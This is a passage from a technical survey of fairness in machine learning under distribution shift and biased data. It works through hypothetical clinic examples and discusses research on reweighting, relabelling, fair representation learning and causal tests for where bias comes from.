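Suppose group 1's prevalence falls from 0.41 in the baseline clinic to 0.258, its value in the label-shift clinic, and the clinic still flags middle and high readings. The true positive rate stays at 0.878 and the false positive rate at 0.237. The flag rate drops from 0.500 to 0.403 and precision from 0.72 to 0.56, so group 1 no longer matches group 0 on flag rate or precision.

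Asiaee and Aryan prove that demographic parity can hold before and after such a shift only in special cases. Apart from classifiers that do no better than chance, the changes in prevalence must satisfy

(π₀′ − π₀) / (π₁′ − π₁) = (TPR₁ − FPR₁) / (TPR₀ − FPR₀)

where the subscripts stand for the groups and the primes for values after the shift. In a clinic with equal error rates, the prevalence would have to change by the same number of percentage points in both groups.

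The formula for the flag rate also has a practical use. Solved for prevalence, it gives

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

so the clinic can work out that group 1's prevalence is now 0.258 from the new flag rate of 0.403, without a single new diagnosis. From that it can estimate its new precision and number of mistakes.

The guarantee applies to an unchanged classifier. If the clinic updates its scores to match the new prevalence, it gets the group-aware predictor of the label-shift clinic, which makes fewer mistakes but has unequal error rates.

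On simulated data, the gap in error rates stayed at about 0.03 however much Asiaee and Aryan changed the prevalence, while the gap in flag rates grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2. They also tested census, criminal justice and medical spending records, but they resampled those records so that only the prevalence changed. The experiments therefore confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about how often real shifts change only the prevalence.

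### When the inputs or the population change

In *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2019) propose a way to build a model that is accurate and fair in a place from which the developer has no data. The developer marks the expected differences between places on the causal graph, then uses only inputs that satisfy the conditions for both accuracy and the chosen fairness criterion.

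Their example is diagnosing flu from a person's age group, exposure to the virus and temperature. Age and exposure affect the chance of flu. Flu raises temperature by an amount that depends on age. Collection sites differ in the age mix of their patients and in how well they measure temperature, so temperature is a collider on the path site → temperature ← flu. A model that uses temperature learns a relation that changes from site to site, whereas one that uses only age and exposure is stable.

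Dropping temperature made the model stable but not fair. In simulations with a large shift, it gave much better accuracy at the new site but a wider gap in error rates between age groups. Training the same model with a constraint that keeps those error rates close held both accuracy and fairness steady. When the shift was small, dropping temperature lost useful information for little benefit.

They also predicted acute kidney injury for about 24,000 intensive-care patients. They removed half of the women from the training data and deleted one blood test for half of the patients in the test data. Their method reduced the gap in error rates between the sexes by 47% on the test data and lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking that suits rare outcomes, by 0.8%. Since they created the shift themselves, they knew which input to leave out.

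A hospital would have to guess whether most of the conditions hold, because, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, they can't be tested without labelled data from the new place. The method also excludes shifts that act directly on the outcome, such as a new source of disease. A change in the mix of groups is the easiest case, because it leaves a fixed predictor's rates within each group unchanged. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines fairness as stability when the mix changes, so the developer needn't know the future mix.

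### Two medical cases with several shifts at once

Real shifts may change everything at once. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on American test cases and 12.86 percentage points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

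To find out why, they drew a graph in which age and sex affect the skin condition, and all three affect the photographs. For each variable, they reweighted the two datasets so that its causes had the same distribution in both, then tested whether the variable still differed. It did at every step, so none of the three requirements for transfer was met. The Colombian patients were older (median age 44, against 40), three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed among people with the same condition.

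Their other case used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They trained a model to predict stays of more than three days on 80% of 17,641 patients from general units, then tested it on a held-out tenth of those patients and on 10,442 patients from cardiac units. The model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, but more accurate for them in the cardiac units. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, so comparing only the size of the gap would have missed this reversal.

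They then adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units. The gap in error rates fell almost to zero in those units, but in the cardiac units it rose from 0.05 to 0.16, and the accuracy gap grew to 11.4 points. Equalising flag rates in the general units did not help in the cardiac units either. The approach of Singh and colleagues could not be used, because under this graph it would have left the model with no inputs.

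These results don't contradict Asiaee and Aryan's guarantee, which requires the distribution of inputs to stay the same among people with the same group and outcome, because the type of unit also affected patients' other illnesses and treatments. Schrouff and colleagues warn that their tests can reveal a shift but can't prove that one is absent, particularly in small samples. A hospital that relies on equal error rates transferring would do better to check them on a labelled sample of its own patients.

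### Estimating performance without labels from the new place

Sometimes there is no labelled sample from the new place, and the labels from the old one cover only the people whom somebody chose to test. Ulichney and Coston (June 2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to estimate a fixed model's average error in that situation. Each labelled case gets a weight:

weight = (how common its inputs are in the new place / how common they are in the old one) / chance that such a case has a label

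Suppose the baseline clinic, which flags middle and high readings, has test results for 40% of people with low readings, 20% of those with middle readings and all of those with high readings. The rule misclassifies 64 of these 460 people, an error rate of 13.9%. The true rate in the clinic is higher, at 19%, because people with middle readings are the hardest to classify and the least often tested. The clinic wants to use the rule in a district where 20% of people have low readings, 60% have middle readings and 20% have high readings.

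Each labelled low or high reader gets a weight of 1, and each labelled middle reader a weight of 10. The rule makes 20 mistakes among the low readers, 24 among the middle readers and 20 among the high readers, so the weighted total is 280. Dividing this by the clinic's 1,000 patients gives 28%, the rule's true error rate in the new district.

Most of that estimate comes from sixty middle readers, so a few unusual patients could distort it. Ulichney and Coston reduce this problem by adding a second model that predicts the error at each combination of inputs. They average its predictions over the people in the new place and use the weighted labelled cases only to correct its mistakes.

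They tested the method on records from American intensive-care units, with one hospital as the source and three others with different patients as targets. When they simulated the outcomes, so that they knew the right answer, their estimates had the least bias in all three targets. Methods that corrected only for the different patients or only for the missing labels could be far off, though one or the other sometimes matched the new method's typical error. They also used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. The methods often disagreed on these data, but nobody can tell which estimate was right without the missing results.

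The method requires that labelling depended only on recorded inputs, that the risk at given inputs is the same in both places, that every kind of patient had some chance of being labelled, and that the old data cover the kinds of people in the new place. In simulations where an unrecorded factor influenced both testing and outcome, every method became biased as that factor's influence grew. Ulichney and Coston estimate overall error, not gaps between groups. A hospital could apply the method to each group separately, but each estimate would then be based on fewer labelled patients.

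It also treats the existing labels as correct. In the clinic whose doctors miss a quarter of group 1's cases, it would reproduce the recorded 76.3% and 73.3% and so lead to the choice of the worse rule.

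## Corrections, and the cause of bias each one assumes

In the clinic whose doctors miss a quarter of group 1's cases, ordinary training flags middle and high readings in group 0 but only high readings in group 1. Suppose the developer keeps the faulty data but also requires both groups to have the same true positive rate on the recorded labels. This criterion, called equal opportunity, is the half of equal error rates that concerns people with the outcome.

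Flagging only high readings gives a recorded true positive rate of 0.439 in either group, and flagging middle and high readings gives 0.878. To meet the requirement, the developer therefore has to use the same rule for both groups. Over the 2,000 people, the first rule disagrees with 487.5 recorded labels and the second with 457.5. Flagging everybody or nobody does much worse. The developer therefore flags middle and high readings, which is the right rule and has a true positive rate of 0.878 in both groups on the true outcomes.

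The same requirement does harm in the covariate-shift clinic, where every record is correct and group 1 has 700 low, 200 middle and 100 high readings. The best rule there has a true positive rate of 0.878 in group 0 and 0.75 in group 1. Raising group 1's rate to 0.878 would require catching another 36 ill people, all of whom have low readings. Only one in ten people with low readings is ill, so the clinic would have to flag about 359 of them, and its mistakes in group 1 would rise from 160 to 447 per 1,000 people. An algorithm that minimises total mistakes would instead lower group 0's rate to 0.75. It would stop flagging about 88 people in group 0 with middle readings, more than half of them ill, and nobody in group 1 would benefit.

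The correction can also do harm on an identical file if the recorded labels were right. Group 1 would then really have risks of 0.075, 0.45 and 0.675 at the three readings, and flagging its members with the middle reading would add 30 mistakes per 1,000 people in the group.

### Conditions for recovering the right rule

Blum and Stangl's *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) works out when learning from biased data under a fairness requirement recovers the best rule for the true population. In its model each group has its own best rule, and everyone has the same probability η of a true outcome that disagrees with their group's rule. Both rules flag the same share of their group, so the outcome is equally common in the two groups. One group's records are sound. The other group makes up a share r of the population, and its records can be biased in two ways. People with the outcome stay in the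 data with probability k₁ and people without it with probability k₀. Labellers then wrongly record a share b of the remaining people with the outcome as not having it.

With unlimited data, the most accurate rule on the biased records that equalises true positive rates is the right rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2b)k₁ − ηk₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)k₀ − η(1 − 2b)k₁] > 0

The proof first shows that the right rule still satisfies the requirement on the biased data. Both faults affect people with the outcome at random, whatever their inputs, so the rule's true positive rate doesn't change. Among the other rules that satisfy the requirement, only flagging nobody and flagging everybody could do better. The first inequality ensures that the right rule makes fewer recorded mistakes than flagging nobody, and the second that it makes fewer than flagging everybody. If either inequality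 fails, the corresponding extreme rule does better on the biased data.

The correction relies on the group with sound records, because a rule that flags nobody in the other group must also flag nobody in this one, where that is a serious mistake. If the group with faulty records is at most a quarter of the population, the correction selects the right rule for every η below 1/3, however severe the faults.

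The clinic does not fit the model exactly, because its middle readers are much harder to classify than its high readers. But the decision there depends on the middle readers, for whom η is 0.4, and with no patients missing from the data the first inequality becomes r × b < 1/6. If the groups are the same size, requiring equal true positive rates restores the right rule as long as doctors miss fewer than a third of group 1's cases. Ordinary group-aware training learns the wrong rule once they miss more than a sixth. If group 1 were less than a sixth of the patients, the requirement would work however many cases the doctors missed.

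Blum and Stangl compare three corrections. The two fairness requirements recover the right rule only within limits on r, η and the severity of the faults. Reweighting has no such limits in the two cases where it works:

| Correction | People with the outcome missing | People with the outcome mislabelled | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true positive rates | recovers | recovers | recovers |
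| Equal true and false positive rates | recovers | fails | fails |
| Reweighting the records | recovers | recovers | fails |

Equalising error rates fails on mislabelled data because wrong labels inflate the false positive rate of a good rule. In the clinic, flagging middle and high readings in group 1 appears to produce 230 false alarms, but 90 of these are ill patients without a diagnosis. To equalise the recorded false positive rates without lowering group 1's true positive rate, the clinic would have to falsely flag about 56 more healthy people in group 0.

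Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity for every kind of bias they study. They are right about missing people, but rejecting it for mislabelling alone seems to be a mistake, since in the clinic demographic parity selects the same rule as equal true positive rates.

The assumption that errors occur at random matters more. In the clinic whose doctors mostly miss faint cases in group 1, flagging only high readings gives that group a true positive rate of 0.878 on the recorded labels, equal to group 0's. Ordinary training therefore meets the requirement without any correction, but the clinic still misses 230 of group 1's 410 ill patients.

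*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the recovery result to other fairness constraints, other kinds of bias and arbitrary data distributions. The extension requires the most accurate rule on the true data to be fair and robust. The covariate-shift clinic does not meet this condition because its most accurate rule has unequal true positive rates.

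### Which fair worlds fit a dataset

The choice of correction therefore depends on what the data looked like before the bias. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *How to be fair?*. They treat the dataset as a distorted version of a fair world, and ask which fair worlds and which distortions could have produced it. In a fair world, either the outcome is equally common in both groups, or people with the same inputs have the same risk whatever their group. The distortion is either label errors or selection, and in both cases depends only on a person's group and true outcome.

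Take equal prevalence and label errors. By the label-noise formula, no recorded risk can exceed 1 − b. If the highest recorded risk in a group is 0.9, its labellers can have missed at most a tenth of the cases, which puts a ceiling on the true prevalence. The same reasoning about false positives gives a floor:

1 − P(Y = 0 | a) / max P(Y = 0 | x, a) ≤ true prevalence ≤ P(Y = 1 | a) / max P(Y = 1 | x, a)

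where each maximum is over the inputs x. If the ranges for the two groups don't overlap, label errors of this kind cannot have turned a world with equal prevalence into the dataset.

Group 0's complete records give a range of 0.344 to 0.456. Group 1's range overlaps this in the file with a quarter of cases undiagnosed (0.251 to 0.456), but lies entirely below it in the accurate records of the covariate-shift clinic (0.200 to 0.311).

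The other combinations have their own tests. If people with the same inputs had the same risk before labellers made errors, then one group's recorded risks are a straight-line function of the other's. If selection did the damage instead, one group's recorded odds are a constant multiple of the other's. Equal prevalence followed by selection has no test, because it can produce any dataset. For the three clinic files, the results are:

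| File | Equal prevalence, label errors | Equal prevalence, selection | Equal risk at each reading, label errors | Equal risk at each reading, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of group 1's cases undiagnosed | possible | possible | possible | ruled out |
| Half of group 1's ill patients missing | ruled out | possible | ruled out | possible |
| Accurate records, lower readings in group 1 | ruled out | possible | possible | possible |

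The table narrows the options, but never to just one. The second file, for example, is identical to the accurate file from the label-shift clinic, where nothing needs correcting. Even when the right column is known, a range of error rates usually fits. Favier and colleagues point out that converting recorded risks into fair ones keeps people in the same order within each group, so the correction amounts to giving each group its own threshold. The assumed fair world determines those thresholds. The tests also require that the recorded risks be known exactly and that errors not depend on the inputs, and Favier and colleagues concede that real data may meet neither condition.

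Their most useful result is that enforcing demographic parity after selection can move a model's predictions away from the true risks. Suppose the outcome was equally common in both groups, and selection then removed people with the outcome from one of them. The average true risk of the people left in the data would differ between the groups, but demographic parity would force the average predictions to be equal.

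In the file missing half of group 1's ill patients, the right rule flags 50% of group 0 and 40.3% of group 1. The way to equalise these rates on the file with the least loss of accuracy is to stop flagging about 97 group 0 patients with middle readings. In the full population, group 0's true positive rate would then fall to 0.735, while group 1's would be 0.878. The correction overshoots and harms group 0, whose records had no fault.

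Favier and colleagues use this to explain an experiment by Wick and colleagues, who added increasing amounts of bias to synthetic fair data. Models that minimised the gap in flag rates came close to the fair data under label bias. Under selection bias they went wrong, except for one that measured the gap on a separate, unbiased sample without labels.

In their own experiment, also on synthetic data, Favier and colleagues compared an uncorrected model with four corrections. A method that equalises flag rates during training performed best under label bias and poorly under selection bias, as the theory predicts. Reweighting performed poorly even under selection bias, which it is suited to correcting. The researchers could not explain why, but suspect that the underlying model, a random forest, responds weakly to weights.

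### Weights, copies and changed labels

Reweighting makes some records count for more than others in training. The file missing half of group 1's ill patients has 205 ill and 590 well people in group 1, and 410 ill and 590 well in group 0. If each ill patient in group 1 counts twice, the proportions match, group 1's odds of illness double at every reading, and the model learns risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. This exactly reverses the odds formula for selection. In the label-shift clinic, which has the same file, the same weights raise the score of group 1's middle readers from the correct 0.429 to 0.6. The clinic would then flag them, although most are well.

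The best-known version of the method, by Kamiran and Calders, weights all four combinations of group and label so that group and label are independent in the weighted data. Favier and colleagues show that this multiplies each group's odds by P(a | Y = 0) / P(a | Y = 1), where a is the group. In the same file these factors are 0.75 for group 0 and 1.5 for group 1. Both groups then get scores of 0.077, 0.529 and 0.871, which lead to the right decisions but understate everyone's risk. The method takes the file's overall prevalence of 34% as correct, when the true figure is 41%. It therefore assumes that selection left the overall prevalence unchanged.

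Resampling has the same effect by copying or deleting records, so it makes the same assumption. Deleting a random half of group 1's well patients would also restore the right risks, but would discard 295 sound records.

Reweighting corrects missed diagnoses less well. In the file with a quarter of group 1's cases undiagnosed, each recorded case would need a weight of 1.565 to match group 0's proportions of ill and well people. The model would then learn risks of 0.113, 0.561 and 0.765. These lead to the right decisions, but the score for high readings is far below the true 0.9. Missing a quarter of cases at every reading multiplies the recorded odds of illness by 0.73 at low readings, 0.55 at middle ones and 0.23 at high ones, so no single weight can correct all three.

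Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, give conditions under which weights correct biased labels. They assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness criterion, and that the labeller stays as close to the truth as possible while showing a certain amount of bias. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Under these assumptions, training on suitably weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people count for more than others.

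If the criterion is demographic parity, the assumed bias multiplies each group's odds by a constant, just as selection on the outcome does. To halve the odds at every reading, a doctor would have to miss 47% of the ill patients with low readings, 29% of those with middle readings and 9% of those with high readings. This pattern plausibly describes a doctor who overlooks faint cases, but it poorly describes a language model that fails on a random quarter of reports.

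Their algorithm finds the weights by training a model, measuring how far it is from the criterion, adjusting the weights and training again. It repeats this until the groups look alike, even if their true labels differ.

Relabelling, also called massaging, changes recorded labels, usually those that look most doubtful given the person's score. In the clinic with missed diagnoses, group 1 has 307.5 recorded cases and would need 102.5 more to match group 0. Starting with the highest readings, the developer would change all 65 negative labels among high readers to positive, then 37.5 among middle readers. The new risks would be 0.075, 0.575 and 1 for low, middle and high readers, and the clinic would again make the right decisions. But only about 55 of the changed labels belong to ill patients. The other 47 or so were correct before the change, so the file would have nearly as many wrong labels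 as it did at the start.

This form of relabelling assumes that labellers erred mainly on people who look most like positive cases, but the doctors in this example erred at random. Jiang and Nachum prefer weights partly because a court could regard training on altered labels as training on falsified data.

Reweighting can also fail unnoticed when two faults occur together. In an example by Blum and Stangl, scaled here to 400 people, a quarter of a group has the outcome, and the inputs are enough to identify them perfectly. Two thirds of the people without the outcome are missing from the data, and labellers miss half of those with it. That leaves 50 recorded positives among 200 people, which is still a quarter. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, even though half of the people who should be flagged have negative labels.

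### Testing corrections on data with a known bias

Most comparisons of these methods can't reveal such failures, because they train and test on the same biased records. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, reviewed nine earlier comparisons and found only one that based its main findings even partly on fair test data. They propose starting with real datasets that show little discrimination, treating them as the fair world, adding a known bias to the training data and testing on data without it.

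The experiments simulate label bias in datasets whose labels come from a numerical score, such as an exam grade with a pass mark. They subtract a penalty from the disadvantaged group's scores, add random noise and apply the pass mark again. They also test three kinds of selection bias, one of which removes members of the disadvantaged group at random.

Legast and colleagues found that the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy disappeared when they tested on the unbiased data, as did the trade-off between group fairness and the equal treatment of similar individuals. The best correction depended on the kind of bias, its strength and the dataset. *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2025), an earlier paper, reached a similar conclusion about reweighting, massaging and leaving the sensitive attribute out of the inputs.

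These experiments depend on the choice of starting data, which may contain bias even if it records little discrimination, for example if labellers have hidden a real difference. They also test only one type of label bias. Apart from the noise, the penalty changes only the labels of people just above the pass mark, whereas Blum and Stangl's labellers miss people at random. A correction that works well on one type may work badly on the other, although the papers call both label bias.

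In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (January 2026), Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues used standard algorithms to infer causal graphs from data. These algorithms often leave the direction of some arrows open. In census income data, for example, the arrow between gender and occupation could point either way. They fitted a model to each version of the graph, generated new datasets from the models and discarded samples that looked unlike the original data. They then searched for pairs of datasets where a fairness practice narrowed the gap in true positive rates in one dataset and widened it in the other.

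Monjezi and colleagues found many such pairs. They tested two methods that adjust a finished model's predictions, using five datasets and three training algorithms. Choosing a separate threshold for each group was reliable in 5 of the 15 combinations of dataset and algorithm, and a method that balances error rates against calibration was reliable in 2. With logistic regression on the census data, separate thresholds widened the gap by 0.27 in one generated dataset and narrowed it by 0.10 in its neighbour. Dropping the sensitive attribute also had opposite effects under graphs that fitted the data about equally well. When they repeated the feature-selection tests on the original datasets alone, the practices looked much more reliable.

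Because the search looks for the worst case, these counts show that a correction can fail, but not how often it does. The method assumes that no hidden variable influences two others and that the generated labels are true. It therefore tests whether a correction still works when the graph changes, but not whether it repairs faulty records.

### Removing group information from a network

Fair representation learning corrects the model's internal features instead of its data or its thresholds. A neural network turns the input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and predicts the label from them. In the most common version, a second network is trained to predict the group from the representation, and training penalises the first network when the second succeeds. The goal is a representation R that is independent of the group A and keeps as much other information as possible.

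Predictions made from a representation that is independent of the group satisfy demographic parity, which was the original purpose of the method. Researchers later used the method to improve accuracy for disadvantaged groups, with mixed results. For example, it worked on pictures of coloured digits but failed on a more complex image benchmark.

In 2024, Jones and colleagues proposed two definitions to explain these results. They use mutual information, I(A; R), which measures how much R reveals about A and is zero if the two are independent. R_fair is the fair representation, and R_ord is the one that ordinary training produces.

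- The method is effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have encoded, so that in the training data I(A; R_ord) > I(A; R_fair) = 0.
- The method is harmless if it loses nothing useful for the prediction, so that in the test data I(Y; R_fair) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A).

Their futility theorem states that no representation can be both effective and harmless when the training and test data have the same distribution. The proof assumes that ordinary training uses exactly the inputs it needs to predict the label, so an ordinary model encodes group information only if the training data violate the no-bias criterion. The method can therefore be effective only on biased training data. A fair representation can use only X_Z, so it can be harmless only on test data that satisfy the criterion and therefore have a different distribution from the training data.

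Both steps assume that a function of X_Z is independent of the group, which is often false. In the covariate-shift clinic, X_Z is the reading, and the no-bias criterion holds because the group adds no information once the reading is known. But group 1 makes up 58% of patients with low readings and a third of those with high readings, so a model that uses only the reading still encodes group information. Of the three disparities, only annotation disparity leaves X_Z independent of the group.

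The second step fails in the clinic where group 1's machine reads one level too low, if the images also show which machine took them. These data violate the no-bias criterion, because a recorded low reading corresponds to a risk of 0.1 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1. But a representation can use the machine's mark to recover the true reading without losing any useful information. This representation is independent of the group, because both groups have 500 low, 300 middle and 200 high true readings. A fair representation can therefore be harmless on biased data, though here it has to use X_A.

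The theorem's conclusion survives by a shorter route that doesn't split the input at all:

1. If the representation is harmless, the rest of the input adds nothing to it about the label, so P(Y = 1 | X) can be worked out from R_fair alone.
2. R_fair is independent of the group, so P(Y = 1 | X) is independent of the group too.
3. An ordinary model that keeps only P(Y = 1 | X) therefore encodes no group information, and the method has nothing to remove.

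This argument needs a stronger assumption than the original one, that ordinary training keeps only the probability of the label. Real networks keep more than that. In the clinic with the misreading machine, a network that stored both the recorded reading and the machine's mark would encode the group, and removing this surplus would be effective and harmless. But it would not improve the predictions, because no representation can contain more information about the label than the full input does. In their 2025 primer, Jones and Glocker point out that preventing a model from using information helps only if that information's predictive power is spurious and will disappear where people use the model.

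It also follows from the second step of the argument that the method can be harmless in distribution only on datasets where the best predictor already satisfies demographic parity. In the covariate-shift clinic, the best predictor does not satisfy it. Equalising flag rates there with the least loss of accuracy would mean no longer flagging 200 of group 0's middle readers, 120 of whom are ill.

### The 660 training runs

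The theorem doesn't apply when the test data lack the bias, so Jones and colleagues ran an experiment. They used the eleven combinations of medical image dataset and sensitive attribute from the earlier study of subgroup separability. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions by altering the data for 50% of the ill people in one group. In the first they blurred these people's images, a presentation disparity. In the second they removed these people from the data, a prevalence disparity. In the third they labelled them healthy, an annotation disparity, although in the paper's appendix they call this a prevalence disparity as well.

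The experiments compared ordinary training with two kinds of fair representation learning. One makes the representation independent of the group, and the other makes it independent of the group among people with the same label. With three methods, four versions of the data, eleven combinations and five repetitions, there were 660 runs.

When both the training and test data were unbiased, removing group information left accuracy about the same or lowered it, as the theorem predicts. The losses were largest where the images contained the least information about the group. Jones and colleagues suggest that in those cases the features that indicate the group are more entangled with those that indicate the disease, so removing the group features also damages the disease features.

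When trained on biased data and tested on unbiased data, the method beat ordinary training only when the bias came from blurred images and separability was high, and the improvement was in the group whose images were blurred. It helped little when patients were dropped or mislabelled. When separability was low, it made predictions substantially worse for both groups under every kind of bias. The second kind of fair representation learning showed the same trends.

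The success may be partly due to how the researchers made the blurred images. They blurred only the images of ill people in one group, so blur indicated both illness and group membership. An ordinary network could learn to treat blur as evidence of disease and then fail on sharp test images. A method that removes traces of the group would tend to remove blur as well. Equipment that blurred the images of ill and healthy people alike would not create this shortcut.

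The poor results for the other two faults are harder to explain from the theory of the best predictor. If doctors miss half of group 1's cases in the clinic, a predictor that knows the group flags nobody in group 1. A predictor with no information about the group flags high readings in both groups, which raises accuracy in group 1 from 59% to 75% and lowers it in group 0 from 81% to 75%. The experiment found no comparable gain for group 1, which suggests that the training method falls well short of the ideal. Jones and colleagues also used the same settings for all the datasets, and these may not have suited every one.

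### Choosing the independence from the graph

A developer who wants to remove group information still has to choose which independence condition to enforce. If the aim is a predictor that uses only X_Z, the causal graph determines the choice.

If the labels are faulty, predictions should be independent of the group overall. If selection depended on the label, predictions should be independent of the group among people with the same label. Both answers match the results of Anthis and Veitch. Independence among people with the same label is also the right requirement when the disease is more common in one group and the labels are correct. Requiring overall independence there would penalise a good disease detector, because it flags a larger share of the group with more disease. In a presentation disparity, A affects X_Z directly and neither kind of independence is guaranteed. The developer would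 need to find a part of X_Z that the group does not influence, or correct for the group's influence, as with the misreading machine.

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) proved that a predictor must satisfy an independence condition if changing an irrelevant attribute is to leave its output unchanged. Which condition applies depends on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, studied the case where the outcome causes the inputs, as it does for most medical images. They connect separation, which extends equal error rates to scores, with a predictor whose error stays stable when the link between group and outcome changes.

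The results of the 660 runs do not support this advice in practice. Overall independence should have worked well on the mislabelled data, and independence among people with the same label should have worked well on the data with patients missing, but neither helped more than a little there. Jones and colleagues observe that requiring independence does not guarantee that a network will find X_Z, because the network can meet the requirement by discarding information about the disease too.

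## Telling the causes apart

Every correction relies on an assumption about what caused the bias, and the records may not reveal whether that assumption is right. Suppose a developer has complete and correct records for group 0 and this file for group 1:

| Reading | Recorded as ill | Recorded as well | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 | 450 | 0.053 |
| Middle | 90 | 120 | 0.429 |
| High | 90 | 20 | 0.818 |
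| All | 205 | 590 | 0.258 |

Two of the earlier clinics produced exactly this file. In the label-shift clinic, group 1 has 795 members, the disease is rarer among them and every record is correct. In the other clinic, group 1 has 1,000 members and matches group 0, but half of its ill members never reached the clinic. The same file would also result if group 1 had 795 members with the same risk at each reading as group 0, but doctors missed 47% of the ill people with low readings, 29% of those with middle readings and 9% of those with high readings.

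| What happened in group 1 | True risk at a middle reading | Right decision for middle readers | Extra mistakes from the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease is rarer | 0.429 | do not flag | 30 |
| Half of the ill are missing | 0.6 | flag | 60 |
| Doctors missed faint cases | 0.6 | flag | 42 |

Any statistic that the developer calculates from the file will be the same under all three histories.

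Hinnefeld and Mammo (2018) ran into this problem when they tested six common fairness metrics in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*. They had records on 129,993 Americans, each with a score for how likely the person was to sign up for a state agency's services. They treated the scores as the truth and added label bias, selection bias or both. To add label bias, they set the score needed for a positive label at 0.3 for white people and 0.7 for Black people.

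In one experiment, race was assigned at random among the white people to make the groups alike, and every metric correctly ranked the unaltered data as the least biased. The other experiment used the real groups, in which 54% of white people and 12% of Black people had positive labels. Every metric showed substantial bias even in the unaltered data, and most hardly changed with the label bias.

### The two premises of "no fair lunch"

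Jones and colleagues argue that for any dataset, one can construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well, and that a predictor or metric appropriate under one will be inappropriate under the other. Every method for measuring or reducing bias therefore depends on assumptions about causes, including ethical assumptions about which causal paths should inform predictions. Jones and colleagues call this claim "no fair lunch", after the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no optimisation method is best for every problem.

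This argument has a premise about evidence and a premise about ethics. The first applies to a dataset taken on its own, and it may stop mattering once somebody counts how many members of group 1 live in the district. No amount of evidence removes the ethical premise, because people who agree that polluting factories made group 0 sicker can still disagree about whether an insurer may use that difference to set prices.

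*No Fair Lunch* gives medical examples that involve both premises. In the examples of Alzheimer's disease and access to dermatology clinics, it is unclear whether the disease is really more common in one group. In the examples of breast density and late referral for ultrasound, a developer who knew all the facts would still have to decide whether the model should use the difference between groups.

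Jones and colleagues accept that independence tests may be enough to identify a shift when there are few possible causal structures, but they consider medical imaging too varied for this. They propose that researchers identify the disparity, judge whether each path is fair, and only then choose metrics and methods. For the first step they suggest three questions: whether the disease is more common in some groups than in others, whether it looks different between groups, and whether similar people get different labels. A developer who answers them from the file alone will find that the disease looks less common in group 1, but it would look that way under all three histories. To answer them better, the developer needs to know how the clinic collected its records.

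### What independence tests can rule out

A causal graph implies that certain variables are independent once the analyst conditions on others. If the data clearly violate one of these independences, the graph is wrong. The developer can test two of these independences on the file.

- **Do people with the same reading have the same recorded risk in both groups (Y ⊥ A | X)?** They do not. Among middle readers, 60% of 300 people in group 0 and 42.9% of 210 people in group 1 have the disease on record. Chance would produce so large a gap less than once in a thousand samples. This rules out covariate shift.
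- **Do people with the same label have the same mix of readings (X ⊥ A | Y)?** They do. In both groups, 12% of those recorded as ill have low readings, 44% have middle readings and 44% have high readings. The mix is also the same among those recorded as well. This is what label shift predicts, and it counts against a faulty machine in one group.

These tests eliminate several explanations, but the three histories pass and fail them in the same way.

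Real datasets have too many inputs for an analyst to compare people with identical values. Pfohl and colleagues get around this by weighting. Their controlled evaluation checks whether a group's performance differs from everyone else's after matching on a chosen control variable V, and has four steps:

1. Choose a performance measure m, such as the error rate, and a control variable. This can be the inputs X, the label Y or the score R.
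2. For each person in the whole dataset, estimate the probability of belonging to group a given V. This is the person's weight, w ∝ P(A = a | V).
3. Take the weighted average of the measure over everyone. The result, M_a, is how well the model would perform on the whole population if V had the same distribution as in group a.
4. Subtract this from the group's actual performance: T_a = E[m(R, Y) | A = a] − M_a.

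If scores and labels are independent of the group given V, T_a is zero and differences in V fully explain the gap. If T_a is clearly different from zero, something besides V must differ between the groups.

In the covariate-shift clinic, the error rate is 16.0% in group 1 and 17.5% overall. Group 1 makes up 58.3% of patients with low readings, 40% of those with middle readings and 33.3% of those with high readings. The error rates at these readings are 10%, 40% and 10%. Weighting each patient by group 1's share at their reading gives an average error rate of 16.0%, the same as group 1's actual rate, so T_1 is zero.

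The table gives T_1 for the error rate of the best group-blind predictor, in percentage points:

| Control variable | Covariate-shift clinic | The file with three histories |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Reading | 0 | +1.9 |
| Label | −1.5 | 0 |

The zeros fall where the causal graphs predict. For the best group-aware predictor, controlling for the score works in every graph that has no selection, because it is equivalent to testing for equal calibration.

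An analyst could also reweight group a to look like the whole population, but each weight would then be 1/P(A = a | V), and a few people with inputs that are very unusual for their group could dominate the result. The weights in step 2 are probabilities, so they can never exceed 1.

Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to their Californian census data, comparing six racial and ethnic groups. Differences in inputs such as occupation, education and working hours explained much of the variation in how well the model predicted income, but generally not the variation in how well it predicted public health insurance. People with similar recorded inputs therefore probably differ in some unrecorded way that matters for insurance.

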